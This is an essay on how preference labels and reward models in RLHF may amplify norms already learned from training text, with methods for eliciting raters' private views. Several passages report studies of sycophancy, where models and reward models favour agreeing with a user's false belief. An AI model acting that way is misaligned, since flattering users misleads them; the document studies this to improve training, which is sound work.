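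Now suppose that 20 of every 100 raters privately favour A but click B because they think most people approve of it. The labels are then 70:30 for B, and the difference in scores is $\ln(7/3)$. With $\beta=1$, the odds for B become $3\times 7/3=7$ to one, or 87.5 percent. With $\beta=0.5$, the factor of 7/3 is squared, and the odds rise to about 16 to one, or 94 percent. With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting in direct preference optimization, the probability of B would exceed 99.9 percent.

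These figures are only an illustration. A real model spreads probability over a vast number of possible answers, training may stop well short of the optimum, and the reward model's scores also depend on labels for other prompts.

The formula has the same form as Bayes's rule, which multiplies the starting odds by the weight of new evidence. Multiplying is justified when the evidence is independent of whatever produced those odds. A friend's restaurant recommendation adds little if the friend is repeating a review you have already read. Likewise, the 20 raters who switched to B may have learned the norm from the same public talk that the base model was trained on, but the formula counts their labels as new evidence.

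Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when fine-tuning strengthens a tendency that the starting model already has. They were studying a different tendency, agreeing with a user's false belief, but their result applies to any feature an answer can have or lack. For two answers it gives

$$\text{change in B's share}=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_B-m_A)}{Z}$$

where $p$ is B's share before fine-tuning and $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the exponential factors for the two answers. With the 70:30 labels and $\beta=1$, B gains 12.5 points if it starts at 75 percent. It would gain 20 points from a start of 50 percent, but fewer than 3 from a start of 95. Biased labels therefore change a model's answers most on questions that its training text left open.

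Shapira and colleagues also tested how often reward models give higher scores to replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user for each one, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When the researchers then generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others. The same training can thus amplify a bias on one question and reduce it on another.

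### Why more labels do not help

Collecting more labels reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias that raters share. Honest labels would have left the fine-tuned model giving B 75 percent of the time. If a developer's raters instead report 70:30 for B on average and $\beta=1$, a hundred labels would usually leave the model giving B between 82 and 92 percent of the time, and ten thousand labels between 87 and 88 percent.

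The developer can't detect the problem by comparing raters with each other either. Ferrara and colleagues proved that labels reveal how raters' biases differ, but not how large the average bias is. Suppose dutiful and permissive answers are equally good, and three raters have biases of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 towards dutiful ones, measured on the same scale as reward scores. Their labels would look the same if dutiful answers were better by 1.0 and the raters' biases were −0.5, 0 and 0.5. In both cases the third rater leans further towards duty than the first, but the developer can't tell from the labels whether raters as a group lean towards duty or are recognising better answers. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice between such readings normative, and note that the data don't determine it.

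They also measured how far a shared bias can spread. Sixty simulated raters, most with a planted bias towards certain names, voted on answers that ended with a signature. When two answers differed only in whether the name was typical of black or white Americans, the answer with the favoured name won about 67 percent of the votes. After direct preference optimization, a small model that had started near an even split signed with the favoured names 99 percent of the time.

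Real raters produced a less uniform result. In a dataset with 227 identified raters, the raters favoured length and formatting such as headings about equally. Training on these labels lengthened the small model's answers by a third, from 289 to 385 tokens (words or parts of words), but barely changed how often it used formatting. A bias in the labels doesn't always show up to the same degree in the model's answers.

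Ferrara and colleagues' correction removed most of the planted bias and about half of the extra length. The method requires someone to name the feature to correct and a computer to detect that feature in each answer. This is easy for length, but to correct for public norms, the developer would first need to know which answer raters thought the public approved of.

More labels also help less than their number suggests when raters share influences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this point about raters working under the same stressful conditions, although they offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, not data. By the standard formula for correlated observations, $n$ labels whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$ are worth

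$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, a thousand labels are worth about twenty. Correlation is a separate problem from a shared lean towards B. If every rater independently had the same lean, a thousand labels would still be a thousand independent observations of a biased answer.

### When the labels do not repeat the text

The argument fails if raters' labels don't follow the norm in the text, or follow it for a reason other than conformity. In each of these cases, the starting model gives B 75 percent of the time and $\beta$ is 1.

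| What raters do | Privately favour B | Labels for B | B after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report their own views, which are evenly split | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Report the norm they perceive | 50% | 70% | 87.5% |
| Report their own views, which mostly match the norm | 70% | 70% | 87.5% |
| Guess that the company wants A | 50% | 30% | 56% |

Raters in the second and third rows produce identical labels and an identical model, so nobody can distinguish the two cases by looking only at the labels or the model. In the third row, no rater has conformed. The model favours the norm more strongly than before only because most raters agree with it.

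In the last row, the demand effect works against the public norm. Raters who think the company dislikes moralising will choose answers that leave the decision to the user, and fine-tuning on those choices will weaken the norm that the base model learned. The labels encode the norm a second time only if raters expect the developer and the public to approve of the same answer.

A developer may also have asked raters what most people would approve of. Labels that follow the norm are then accurate, and any double counting comes from the developer training on them as if they were independent of the text. The same is true if raters sincerely want a public assistant to follow the norm.

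Alternatively, the text may not favour the approved answer to begin with. People confess and complain online under false names, and novels often depict children who stay away from funerals. If the starting model were evenly split, labels of 70:30 would bring B to 70 percent, and public norms would have entered only once, through the raters.

### When raters guess the norm wrongly

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argued that it also misleads others. People judge what is acceptable partly from what others say in public, so a norm can survive after most people have privately stopped believing in it. The base model and the raters could both mistake such a norm for one that most people still believe in, since both learned it from what people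 say in public.

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) found such a mistake among 500 married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, aged 18 to 35, who attended sessions with other men from their area. In private, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but nearly three-quarters underestimated how many others in their session agreed.

The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their session. Of these men, 32 percent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 percent of the others. Several months later, the wives of the informed men were also more likely to have applied for a job outside the home. Correcting a belief about other people changed what some families did. The men were not raters, and letting one's wife work has far greater social consequences than choosing an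 answer, so we can't expect an effect of the same size in labelling.

A rater who underestimates support for a response won't necessarily change her label. If 87 percent of raters favoured response A and each guessed that the figure was 60 percent, a rater who went along with the perceived majority would still click A. Her label would change only if she thought A's supporters were in the minority.

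Even so, a minority of mistaken raters can prevent feedback from correcting a norm that few people hold. Suppose 87 percent of raters privately favour A, but the starting model favours B by three to one because people rarely defend A in public. With $\beta=1$, honest labels would lower the model's probability of B from 75 to 31 percent. If everyone instead labels according to the majority they perceive, and 30 percent wrongly think most people favour B, the labels are 70:30 for A and the probability of B falls only to 56 percent. The labels have not strengthened the norm the model learned from text, but the model still favours B even though 87 percent of raters privately favour A.

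### What preference datasets reward

If raters reported one widely shared norm, different preference datasets should reward roughly the same things. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) examined seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. They used a computer program to find recurring differences between the paired answers, such as whether one used jokes, and estimated how much each difference changed an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

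Some results fit the idea that raters reward what is publicly acceptable. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which people from many countries discussed values and contested topics with chatbots, a neutral and formal tone raised an answer's chance of being preferred by 9 percentage points, while asserting definite opinions lowered it by 8. In Anthropic's 2022 data, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance by 14 points.

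Other datasets show the opposite. On LMArena, a public website where users vote between chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, often because users preferred a toxic alternative. In the Reddit data, giving an unqualified answer raised that chance by 8 points. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) similarly found that general data from such a voting site did not favour politeness, although PRISM and another dataset did.

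The datasets differ in their prompts, candidate answers and raters as well as in whether people were paid, so comparing them can't show that people choose the respectable answer when paid and follow their own tastes when unpaid. Someone who asks a public website for obscene text, for example, presumably wants it whether or not anyone is watching. The results do count against the idea that feedback always adds the same public norm. A developer who mixes several datasets may be training on norms that partly cancel out.

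A pattern in the labels may not reflect a value. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, although three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what users had asked. In the same dataset, saying that the answer depends on the person's preferences and circumstances, much as answer A does in the funeral example, made almost no difference.

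Raters may also reinforce the norms in the text without thinking about others' approval. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes earlier research which found that human preference data favours familiar text, a pattern called typicality bias. The dutiful answer to the funeral question may use familiar phrases, and a rater who chooses it because it reads smoothly would push the model further towards what it already tends to write.

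### Opinions before and after feedback

There is good evidence that models take on opinions from their training text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents used to train three families of models and compared the positions in those documents with the models' answers on eight policy issues, including migration and social welfare. The correlation was 0.88, and the relationship was already present in most of the base models. With only eight issues, that figure is imprecise. The method also counts documents, so people who write more have more influence on the result.

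Evidence about what feedback adds is harder to interpret. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, an early comparison, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put questions from US opinion surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The base models' answers most resembled those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. The answers from OpenAI's feedback-trained models leaned towards those of liberal, well-educated people with high incomes.

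That looks more like replacing the opinions in the text than repeating them. But the tuned models did not agree more with liberals in absolute terms. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, agreement with people who called themselves very liberal fell from 0.768 in the base model davinci to 0.711 in the tuned model text-davinci-003. Agreement with very conservative people fell further, from 0.772 to 0.661.

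Agreement fell with both groups partly because text-davinci-003 typically gave more than 99 percent of its probability to a single option, whereas people in any political group disagree among themselves. Under the fine-tuning formula, a small $\beta$ produces this kind of sharpening. The tuned models also resembled groups that matched what OpenAI had reported about its raters. Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding that the raters caused the shift, because OpenAI had not published its production data or said who labelled it.

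Newer models come closer to survey answers. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared several models with answers from a multi-country survey and found that GPT-5 matched best on average, at 0.86 out of 1, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse. However, respondents may give answers they think are acceptable, so a model that matches them could have learned what people say they believe rather than what they privately think.

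Comparing a base model with a finished chatbot can't show which step of training changed the model's opinions. Before preference training, developers usually fine-tune the base model on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked four models through both steps, using 550 questions on topics such as abortion and immigration. Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' answers substantially and quickly. On immigration, one set of examples raised a model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Another set mainly made the same model more supportive of immigration.

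Preference training on two widely used datasets then changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues describe its effect as minimal, though on climate change two of the three training methods raised support by 20 and 27 points in one model. According to them, the changes were generally small because the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions and differed mainly in style, so the labels carried little information about values. One of the datasets used AI feedback instead of human raters.

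This weakens the claim that ordinary feedback data strongly reinforces public norms. If both answers to the funeral question recommend going and differ only in writing quality, a rater's view of family duty can't affect the label. The result also changes what we should count as the starting point. In the formula, $P_{\text{start}}$ normally comes from the model after supervised fine-tuning, so the three-to-one preference for B could come from the people or models that wrote the example answers, as well as from public text.

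Bhatia and colleagues next created pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When direct preference optimization rewarded the position that the model already favoured, the model came to favour it much more strongly. When it rewarded the opposite position, the model moved only part of the way toward it. We would expect this pattern if training multiplies the starting odds. Training with a separate reward model hardly changed the model's positions in either case, which the researchers attribute to the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

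### Reward models also learn from text

So far, the scores in the formula have come only from raters, but developers usually build the reward model from a language model, which already has biases from its training text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built on Google's Gemma with others built on Meta's Llama. They asked each model what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, and recorded its score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. A reward model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

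The researchers then trained their own reward models, using the same labels for each base model. Differences between the two families narrowed as training went on, but overcoming them seemed to take at least about 100,000 preference pairs. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the others after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models that other researchers had trained with a different method differed strikingly even after more than 630,000 pairs.

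Text can therefore influence a model twice even when every rater is honest and none conforms. Suppose raters are evenly split on family duties in general, but nobody has labelled the funeral question. The reward model has to score the two answers using what it learned elsewhere, and it may have inherited a preference of 0.4 for B from its base model. With $\beta=1$, the odds for B rise from 3 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1, and its share rises from 75 to 82 percent.

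Christian and colleagues did not show that reward models inherit a preference for approved answers in particular, since love and freedom are both publicly respectable. Reward models built on Gemma ranked words about loyalty higher for prompts about both the greatest thing and the worst thing, so it is hard to predict which answers about family duty they would rank higher.

Reward models from different developers share some opinions. In *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), Elle compared seven of them with survey answers from 60 groups of Americans. Some models matched people more closely overall than others, but the order of the groups from closest to furthest was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models tended to be closest to people from the South with less formal education, and were also relatively close to people with low incomes. Santurkar and colleagues had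 found base models closest to people with lower incomes, so the reward models may have kept opinions from their training text. Similar preference data could also explain the resemblance.

No published study appears to separate the norms that raters added from those the model had already learned from text. Bhatia and colleagues leave separating the effects of earlier and later training to future work. Christian and colleagues held the labels fixed and changed the base model, which shows that text matters but doesn't show what raters were reporting. A direct test would also hold the base model fixed and change the labels. One group of raters would give their own views on a set of moral questions, and another would say what they think most people approve of. Training a copy of the same model on each set of labels would show how much perceived norms add. The most useful questions would cover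 topics where private views and perceived norms are known to differ, such as women working outside the home in Saudi Arabia.

### What AI graders would add

Some developers now have an AI grader choose between answers. If the grader learned from the same text as the model it is grading, the two sources in the formula are no longer even partly independent. Suppose the model and the grader both favour B by three to one, and the developer trains the model on the grader's choices. The odds for B become nine to one, or 90 percent, with $\beta=1$ and 27 to one, or 96 percent, with $\beta=0.5$, even though the grader's choices added no new information about funerals.

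Research on AI graders suggests that they favour what is common in text. According to *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, models seem to prefer their own writing largely because they prefer any text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. The paper itself finds that later training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes which text it prefers as a grader. This fits Christian and colleagues' evidence that the base model has a lasting influence on how a reward model scores answers.

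AI graders can also exaggerate human preferences. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that human raters and GPT-4 both favoured long answers, lists, bold type and an affirmative tone, but GPT-4's preferences were typically stronger. Because this finding concerns style and GPT-4 is an old model, it is at most a reason to check whether newer graders exaggerate moral norms in the same way.

AI graders don't all err in the same direction on moral content. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested models that labelled social media posts and similar text for researchers. Some missed harmful content, some flagged harmless content, and some labelled people with strong opinions as neutral. Zephyr, one of the models, missed about 73 percent of offensive language but wrongly flagged only 3 percent of the rest. A grader biased toward neutrality might choose answer A because it leaves the decision to the user,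 even if most of its training text says that one should attend.

Written principles could also counteract the training text. A grader instructed not to tell users what they owe their families should choose A, whatever its training text favours. But instructions may not be enough for every kind of grader. Elle found no sign that adding descriptions of particular groups to the prompts steered reward models away from their existing social biases. A chatbot acting as a grader may follow instructions better than a reward model, which only produces scores.

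Using graders from several companies would not necessarily make their errors independent. Ceron and colleagues chose model families whose training data overlapped as little as possible, yet the collections of text contained very similar positions on the eight policy issues. Three AI graders that agree on the funeral question may have learned the same norm from different copies of public text. A human rater can at least report a view she has never written down, if she is willing to enter it.

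## How can a private judgment be told from an expected answer?

A rater can report her own view only if she has one, and the easiest way to check is to ask her the same question again. If the funeral rater chooses A on Monday and B on Thursday, the developer learns little about what she believes from either choice. Repeating the question can reveal answers with no settled view behind them, but a rater who enters the approved answer every time will still pass the check.

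### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues divide raters' answers into four types:

- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no view and answers because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference is a view that someone forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant, so a change of wording may reverse it.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the measuring, as when a rater misreads the scale.
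- A genuine preference is a real attitude, though it may not be entirely firm.

In 1964, Philip Converse found that many people who were asked the same political question twice, months apart, answered as if at random. Political scientists call such responses non-attitudes. Constructed preferences carry more information than non-attitudes do. A rater who picks A in three contexts out of four has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer can reasonably train on it.

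They first searched PRISM, the dataset of conversations about values and contested topics, for raters who had scored the same model's identical answer to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. Contradictions about greetings and similar exchanges were all non-attitudes. Those about values were mostly constructed preferences. For example, one rater scored a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. Contradictions about the funeral question would probably be constructed preferences too.

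The researchers selected these cases for their large differences, so they don't show how common contradictions are. The researchers also report that the typical PRISM rater's scores differed by at least 15 points on 56 percent of closely matching pairs. That figure probably overstates the problem, because scoring two different answers differently isn't a contradiction, and only 65 of 135 such mismatches on identical prompts involved identical answers.

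The second dataset came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people on Prolific used their own values and judgment to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. One rater gave 100 to one version of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the other. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some raters may have seen a real difference between them.

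### What removing inconsistent raters does

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the most inconsistent PluriHarms raters changes the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. They repeatedly drew five raters at random and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The published percentage seems to add these together, since 28 of 150 is about 18.7 percent. If so, removing the inconsistent half changes about 11 percent of verdicts. Some of those changes would also occur after removing a random half, because a few different scores can change the majority on a closely divided prompt.

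The more consistent raters rated the prompts 13 points more harmful on average. A developer who removes the inconsistent raters therefore raises the average harm rating as well as reducing noise.

Whether that makes the data more accurate depends on how Li and colleagues measured inconsistency. For this test, they grouped the prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and compared the variation in a rater's scores within a theme with the variation across randomly chosen prompts. They did not use repeated questions. By this measure, a rater who gives nearly every prompt about child harm a score of 100 looks more consistent than one who scores mild and severe prompts differently, even though the prompts were deliberately chosen to differ in severity. The filter may therefore have removed some careful raters along with the careless ones.

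Repeating questions avoids this problem. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that she doesn't remember her answer. In their example, this adds only $250 to a $5,000 project.

### A steady answer can still be the expected one

A rater can pass every test of consistency without giving her own view. Suppose the funeral rater always chooses the answer she thinks most people approve of. She'll choose B on Monday and on Thursday, whichever answer appears first and however the developer words the question. She'll also choose the dutiful answer in similar family cases. Someone with no view at all can pass in the same way, by choosing whatever she thinks is the norm.

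Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a valid answer. Their example is a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative when the developer meant something else. A rater who always takes "better" to mean publicly acceptable would also give consistent answers that aren't valid.

A consistency filter can even increase the share of expected answers. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 raters privately favour A and click it, 40 privately favour A but click B, and 30 favour B and click it. Suppose half of the 30 who click A are still weighing the mother's feelings against the son's, and switch when the developer asks again. The filter drops these 15 people, who were reporting their own uncertain judgments, and keeps everyone who was reporting the norm. B's share of the labels then rises from 70 to 82 percent, and its lead in reward score rises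 from 0.85 to 1.54.

### Asking for both answers

A more informative check is to ask a rater what she thinks and, separately, what she expects others to think. Where the two answers differ, her original label can be compared with each. Suppose a rater labels 40 moral questions in the usual way, then some weeks later gives her own view and her prediction for each, and the two differ on 12 questions. If her original labels matched her predictions on ten of those 12, she was probably reporting the perceived norm. If they matched her own views on ten, she probably wasn't.

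In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) collected labels on 2,310 YouTube comments about American politics from about 750 Mechanical Turk workers. Each rater said whether a comment offended them and whether it would offend people of other political leanings. Those other groups were also among the raters, so the researchers could compare the predictions with the groups' own answers. Republicans' predictions were the least accurate. For instance, they expected independents to be offended by a comment calling for Trump to go to prison over the attack on the Capitol, but the independents weren't.

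Agreement among raters would not reveal such errors. In a later analysis of the same data, *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024), Republicans agreed with each other more when predicting other groups' reactions than when giving their own, and so did independents. If preference raters behave similarly, labels that reflect a perceived norm could look more reliable than those that reflect private judgments.

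Image labelling has also used second-order questions. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022), researchers asked each person to consider how "100 crowdsourced workers" might label a picture, so that the labels would reflect the range of plausible answers. Raters have little reason to hide what they see in an ambiguous picture.

Paired questions have two weaknesses when the subject is moral. A rater who answers both in one sitting may adjust one answer to fit the other, so half of the raters should get the questions in the opposite order, or different raters should answer each. More seriously, a rater who hides her view from her employer may also hide it when asked for her "own view". Her two answers will then match, and she'll appear to sincerely agree with the majority.

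### Hiding the individual answer in a count

Survey researchers can let people answer truthfully without revealing their individual answers to a sensitive question. In a list experiment, people are randomly split into two groups. In one group, each person reads several harmless statements and reports only how many are true of them. The other group does the same with a sensitive statement added to the list. The difference between the groups' average counts estimates the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies.

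Blair and colleagues illustrate this with a survey after Kenya's 2007 election. The harmless items included reading a newspaper almost every day to follow the campaign. The sensitive item was voting for a party or politician because they had given the respondent money. The average count was about 1.73 without the sensitive item and 1.96 with it, so about 23 percent of voters had apparently let money influence their vote, clearly more than the share who admitted it when asked directly.

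For the funeral question, the harmless statements could concern travel or pets, and the sensitive one could be "I think it can be right to stay away from an estranged parent's funeral." If the share who agree with the sensitive statement by this method is much higher than the share of named raters who choose A, the named raters are probably withholding their views. The list should include a harmless statement that is true of almost nobody, because a rater who reports that every statement applies to her reveals her answer to the sensitive one.

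Researchers can rarely check a list experiment on a sensitive topic against the truth, but voting is an exception because official records exist. In 1952, 74 percent of Americans in a national survey said they had voted, but official turnout was 63 percent. Across ten list experiments on turnout, Blair and colleagues estimate that direct questions overstated it by 7 points on average, though the true overstatement could be zero. Forgetfulness may explain much of the remaining error, but people may also misreport how many list items apply to them. The results on racial prejudice raise similar doubts. People admitted to about 4 points more prejudice when asked directly than in the list experiments, a difference that could be due to chance, even though the lists should have made prejudice easier to admit.

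The main drawback of a list experiment is its low precision. Only half of the people see the sensitive statement, and the harmless statements add noise. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment needs about 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question to 2,000. A biased direct question can therefore come closer to the truth than an unbiased list. According to *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, with 1,000 respondents the list is the better choice only if the direct question is biased by more than 5.6 percentage points.

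A list experiment can estimate how many raters hold a view, but it doesn't produce a label from any individual rater. It is therefore better for checking a few contested questions than for collecting training data. Like anonymity, it can't help when a rater has no settled view or is protecting her self-image.

Opposite errors can also cancel out in an average. If religious raters understate their tolerance of staying away and secular raters overstate theirs by the same amount, the list and the direct question will give the same average. A developer would have to compare the two methods within each group, which takes even larger samples.

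### Letting chance reverse the question

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed another method, randomised response, in 1965. Each person uses a chance device, such as a spinner that only she can see, to decide which of two opposite statements to respond to. Suppose she responds to "It can be right to refuse to visit a dying parent" with probability 0.75, and otherwise to "It is never right to refuse to visit a dying parent". The researcher hears "yes" or "no" but doesn't know which statement it refers to.

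If $\pi$ is the share of people who think refusing can be right, and $p$ is the probability of getting that statement, the expected share of yes answers is

$$\lambda=p\,\pi+(1-p)(1-\pi)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi=\frac{\lambda-(1-p)}{2p-1}$$

If 40 percent say yes, then $\pi=(0.40-0.25)/0.5=0.30$. Each rater is only partly protected. Before hearing a rater's answer, the researcher would estimate a 30 percent chance that she thinks refusing can be right. After a yes, the chance rises to 56 percent. She can still deny holding that view, but a rater who feared losing her job might want more protection.

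With $n$ people, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{n(2p-1)^2}=\frac{0.40\times0.60}{n\times0.25}=\frac{0.96}{n}$$

If everyone answered a direct question honestly, the estimate would have a variance of $0.30\times0.70/n=0.21/n$. Randomised response has about 4.6 times that variance, so it needs about 4.6 times as many people for the same precision. Moving $p$ closer to 0.5 protects people better but increases the variance.

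The method fails if people don't follow the instructions. Someone who dislikes saying yes to anything on the subject may say no whichever statement she gets. If a tenth of people did this and the rest followed the instructions, the share of yes answers would fall from 40 to 36 percent and the estimate from 30 to 22 percent, and the researcher would see nothing unusual in the data.

Unlike a list experiment, randomised response could produce preference labels. Each rater would spin privately before every question and, a quarter of the time, click the answer she thinks is worse. If 70 percent of raters privately favoured A, about 60 percent of the clicks would go to A, and the formula would recover the 70 percent. A developer would have to make the same correction when training the reward model, or A's lead in reward score would shrink from 0.85 to 0.41. Raters would also have to get used to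 choosing answers they disagree with, and some would surely forget which answer they were supposed to click.

### Paying for answers that are surprisingly common

Hiding an answer removes a reason to misreport it. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, instead uses a payment rule meant to make honest answers earn the most. Each person gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted, so someone in the minority can still be paid well.

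Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, set out the formula. A person $r$ who gives answer $k$ scores

$$u_r=\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}+\alpha\sum_j \bar x_j\ln\frac{y_{rj}}{\bar x_j}$$

Here $\bar x_k$ is the share of people who gave answer $k$, and $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The sum runs over all possible answers $j$, and $y_{rj}$ is person $r$'s own prediction for answer $j$. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

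Suppose everyone predicts that 20 percent of raters will choose A, but 30 percent do. Each rater who chose A scores $\ln(0.30/0.20)\approx0.41$, and each rater who chose B scores $\ln(0.70/0.80)\approx-0.13$. With $\alpha=1$, everyone also loses about 0.03 for the inaccurate prediction. The developer would convert these scores into money.

The incentive to be honest comes from how people estimate others' opinions. People who favour A usually give a higher estimate of A's popularity than people who favour B, because they treat their own reaction as evidence about others. Suppose raters who favour A expect 35 percent to choose it, and raters who favour B expect 25 percent. If the funeral rater trusts her own estimate, she'll think the others have underestimated A. She then expects to score about 0.22 for choosing A and −0.09 for choosing B. A bonus for matching another rater would have paid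 her more for choosing B.

The proof that honesty pays rests on several assumptions:

- People start from shared beliefs about how opinion might be distributed, though the developer needn't know what those beliefs are.
- People with different views make different predictions about the group.
- The group is large, everyone tries to maximise their expected score, and each person expects the others to be honest.

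The assumption about predictions is doubtful when there is a strong public norm. In the earlier example, everyone expected 70 percent to choose B, whatever their own view. A rater with those beliefs expects A and B both to score zero, so the serum gives her no incentive to answer honestly. If everyone had answered honestly, 70 percent would have chosen A and scored 0.85 each, but nobody could have known that in advance. Raters might learn it over many rounds if they saw their scores.

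Another difficulty is that each person in the model has only one piece of private information to report. The funeral rater has two, what she thinks and what she believes others approve of. If she expects the other raters to report the norm as each of them perceives it, then by the same reasoning the serum can reward her for accurately reporting her own perception of the norm instead of what she thinks. The serum also doesn't hide her answer, so the payment has to outweigh any fear of a reviewer.

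Payment schemes also have to work with the way raters are actually paid. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out that such schemes generally guarantee honesty only if pay rises in proportion to the score. If everyone above a cutoff gets a fixed bonus, a rater may prefer an answer that is more likely to clear the cutoff, even if the honest answer would score higher on average. They propose a scheme for questions with two possible answers that works under a wide range of pay rules.

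### How the truth serum has worked in practice

The mathematics of the Bayesian truth serum requires large groups, but Frank, Cebrian and colleagues noted that earlier studies had relied on small experiments. They turned to online platforms, where thousands of people could take part.

Evidence from data workers suggests that incentives can improve accuracy, but it gives little indication of whether they encourage candour. In a 2011 experiment, Shaw, Horton and Chen tested incentive schemes on Mechanical Turk workers who were analysing a website. They named two "clear front-runners", the truth serum and a penalty for disagreeing with other workers, according to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). In theory, a person who expects to be in the minority does best to answer honestly under the truth serum but to go along with the majority under the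 penalty. Since both schemes did well, the improvement may have come from something they share, such as making people think harder about the task. The researchers could also check the answers, so the result can't show whether the serum would lead anyone to admit an unpopular opinion.

The same limit applies to the peer truth serum, a simpler version in which people make no predictions and earn a larger bonus for matching someone else on a less common answer. Faltings and colleagues found that it improved accuracy by up to 80 percent where a shared bias had misled people, but their task was counting phones in a photograph, which doesn't involve private moral views.

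Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a payment scheme specifically for preference labels. A rater compares one pair, and her pay depends on how her choice fits with other raters' choices about related pairs. The scheme assumes that if most people prefer A to B and B to C, then at least as large a majority prefers A to C. Under that assumption, a rater earns the most by being honest when the others are honest, and raters earn more if they are all honest than if they all adopt any other strategy. The researchers tested the scheme on two existing datasets, which can't show how people would respond to the payments. Labels that followed a shared ranking of what is publicly acceptable would also satisfy the assumption.

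In the most recent use of the truth serum in AI, Mytsyk and colleagues used a language model instead of human raters. The model answered each question many times while a user pressed it towards a particular view, and the researchers scored the answers as if they came from different people. After training on those scores, the model changed its answer under pressure 4 percent of the time, down from 23 percent, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 percent. This is evidence that the formula can serve as a training signal, but not that it makes human raters candid, because the model had no employer to please or reputation to protect.

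### The missing experiment

Each of these methods leaves some explanation open, so the clearest test would change several parts of the rating job at once and compare the labels. A developer would give the same pairs of answers to everyone and randomly assign each rater to one version of each of the following:

- the question, which asks which answer she herself thinks is morally better, which one most people would approve of, or which one the developer would prefer;
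- anonymity, where either the vendor deletes her ID before anyone reads the labels or a reviewer sees her name;
- pay, which is either a flat rate or a lower rate plus a bonus for matching another rater in her group.

That makes twelve groups. A thirteenth should work under ordinary conditions, with its members' names visible, flat pay and the usual question of which answer is better. Without this group, the experiment would show what raters can do when asked, but not what existing labels record.

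The two answers in each pair must take different moral positions. Before the experiment, separate raters should say which answer most people would approve of and which one the developer would prefer. The experiment should include pairs where these differ, because otherwise nobody could tell a demand effect from conformity to the public norm. The analysis would then count how often each group in the experiment chooses the publicly approved answer.

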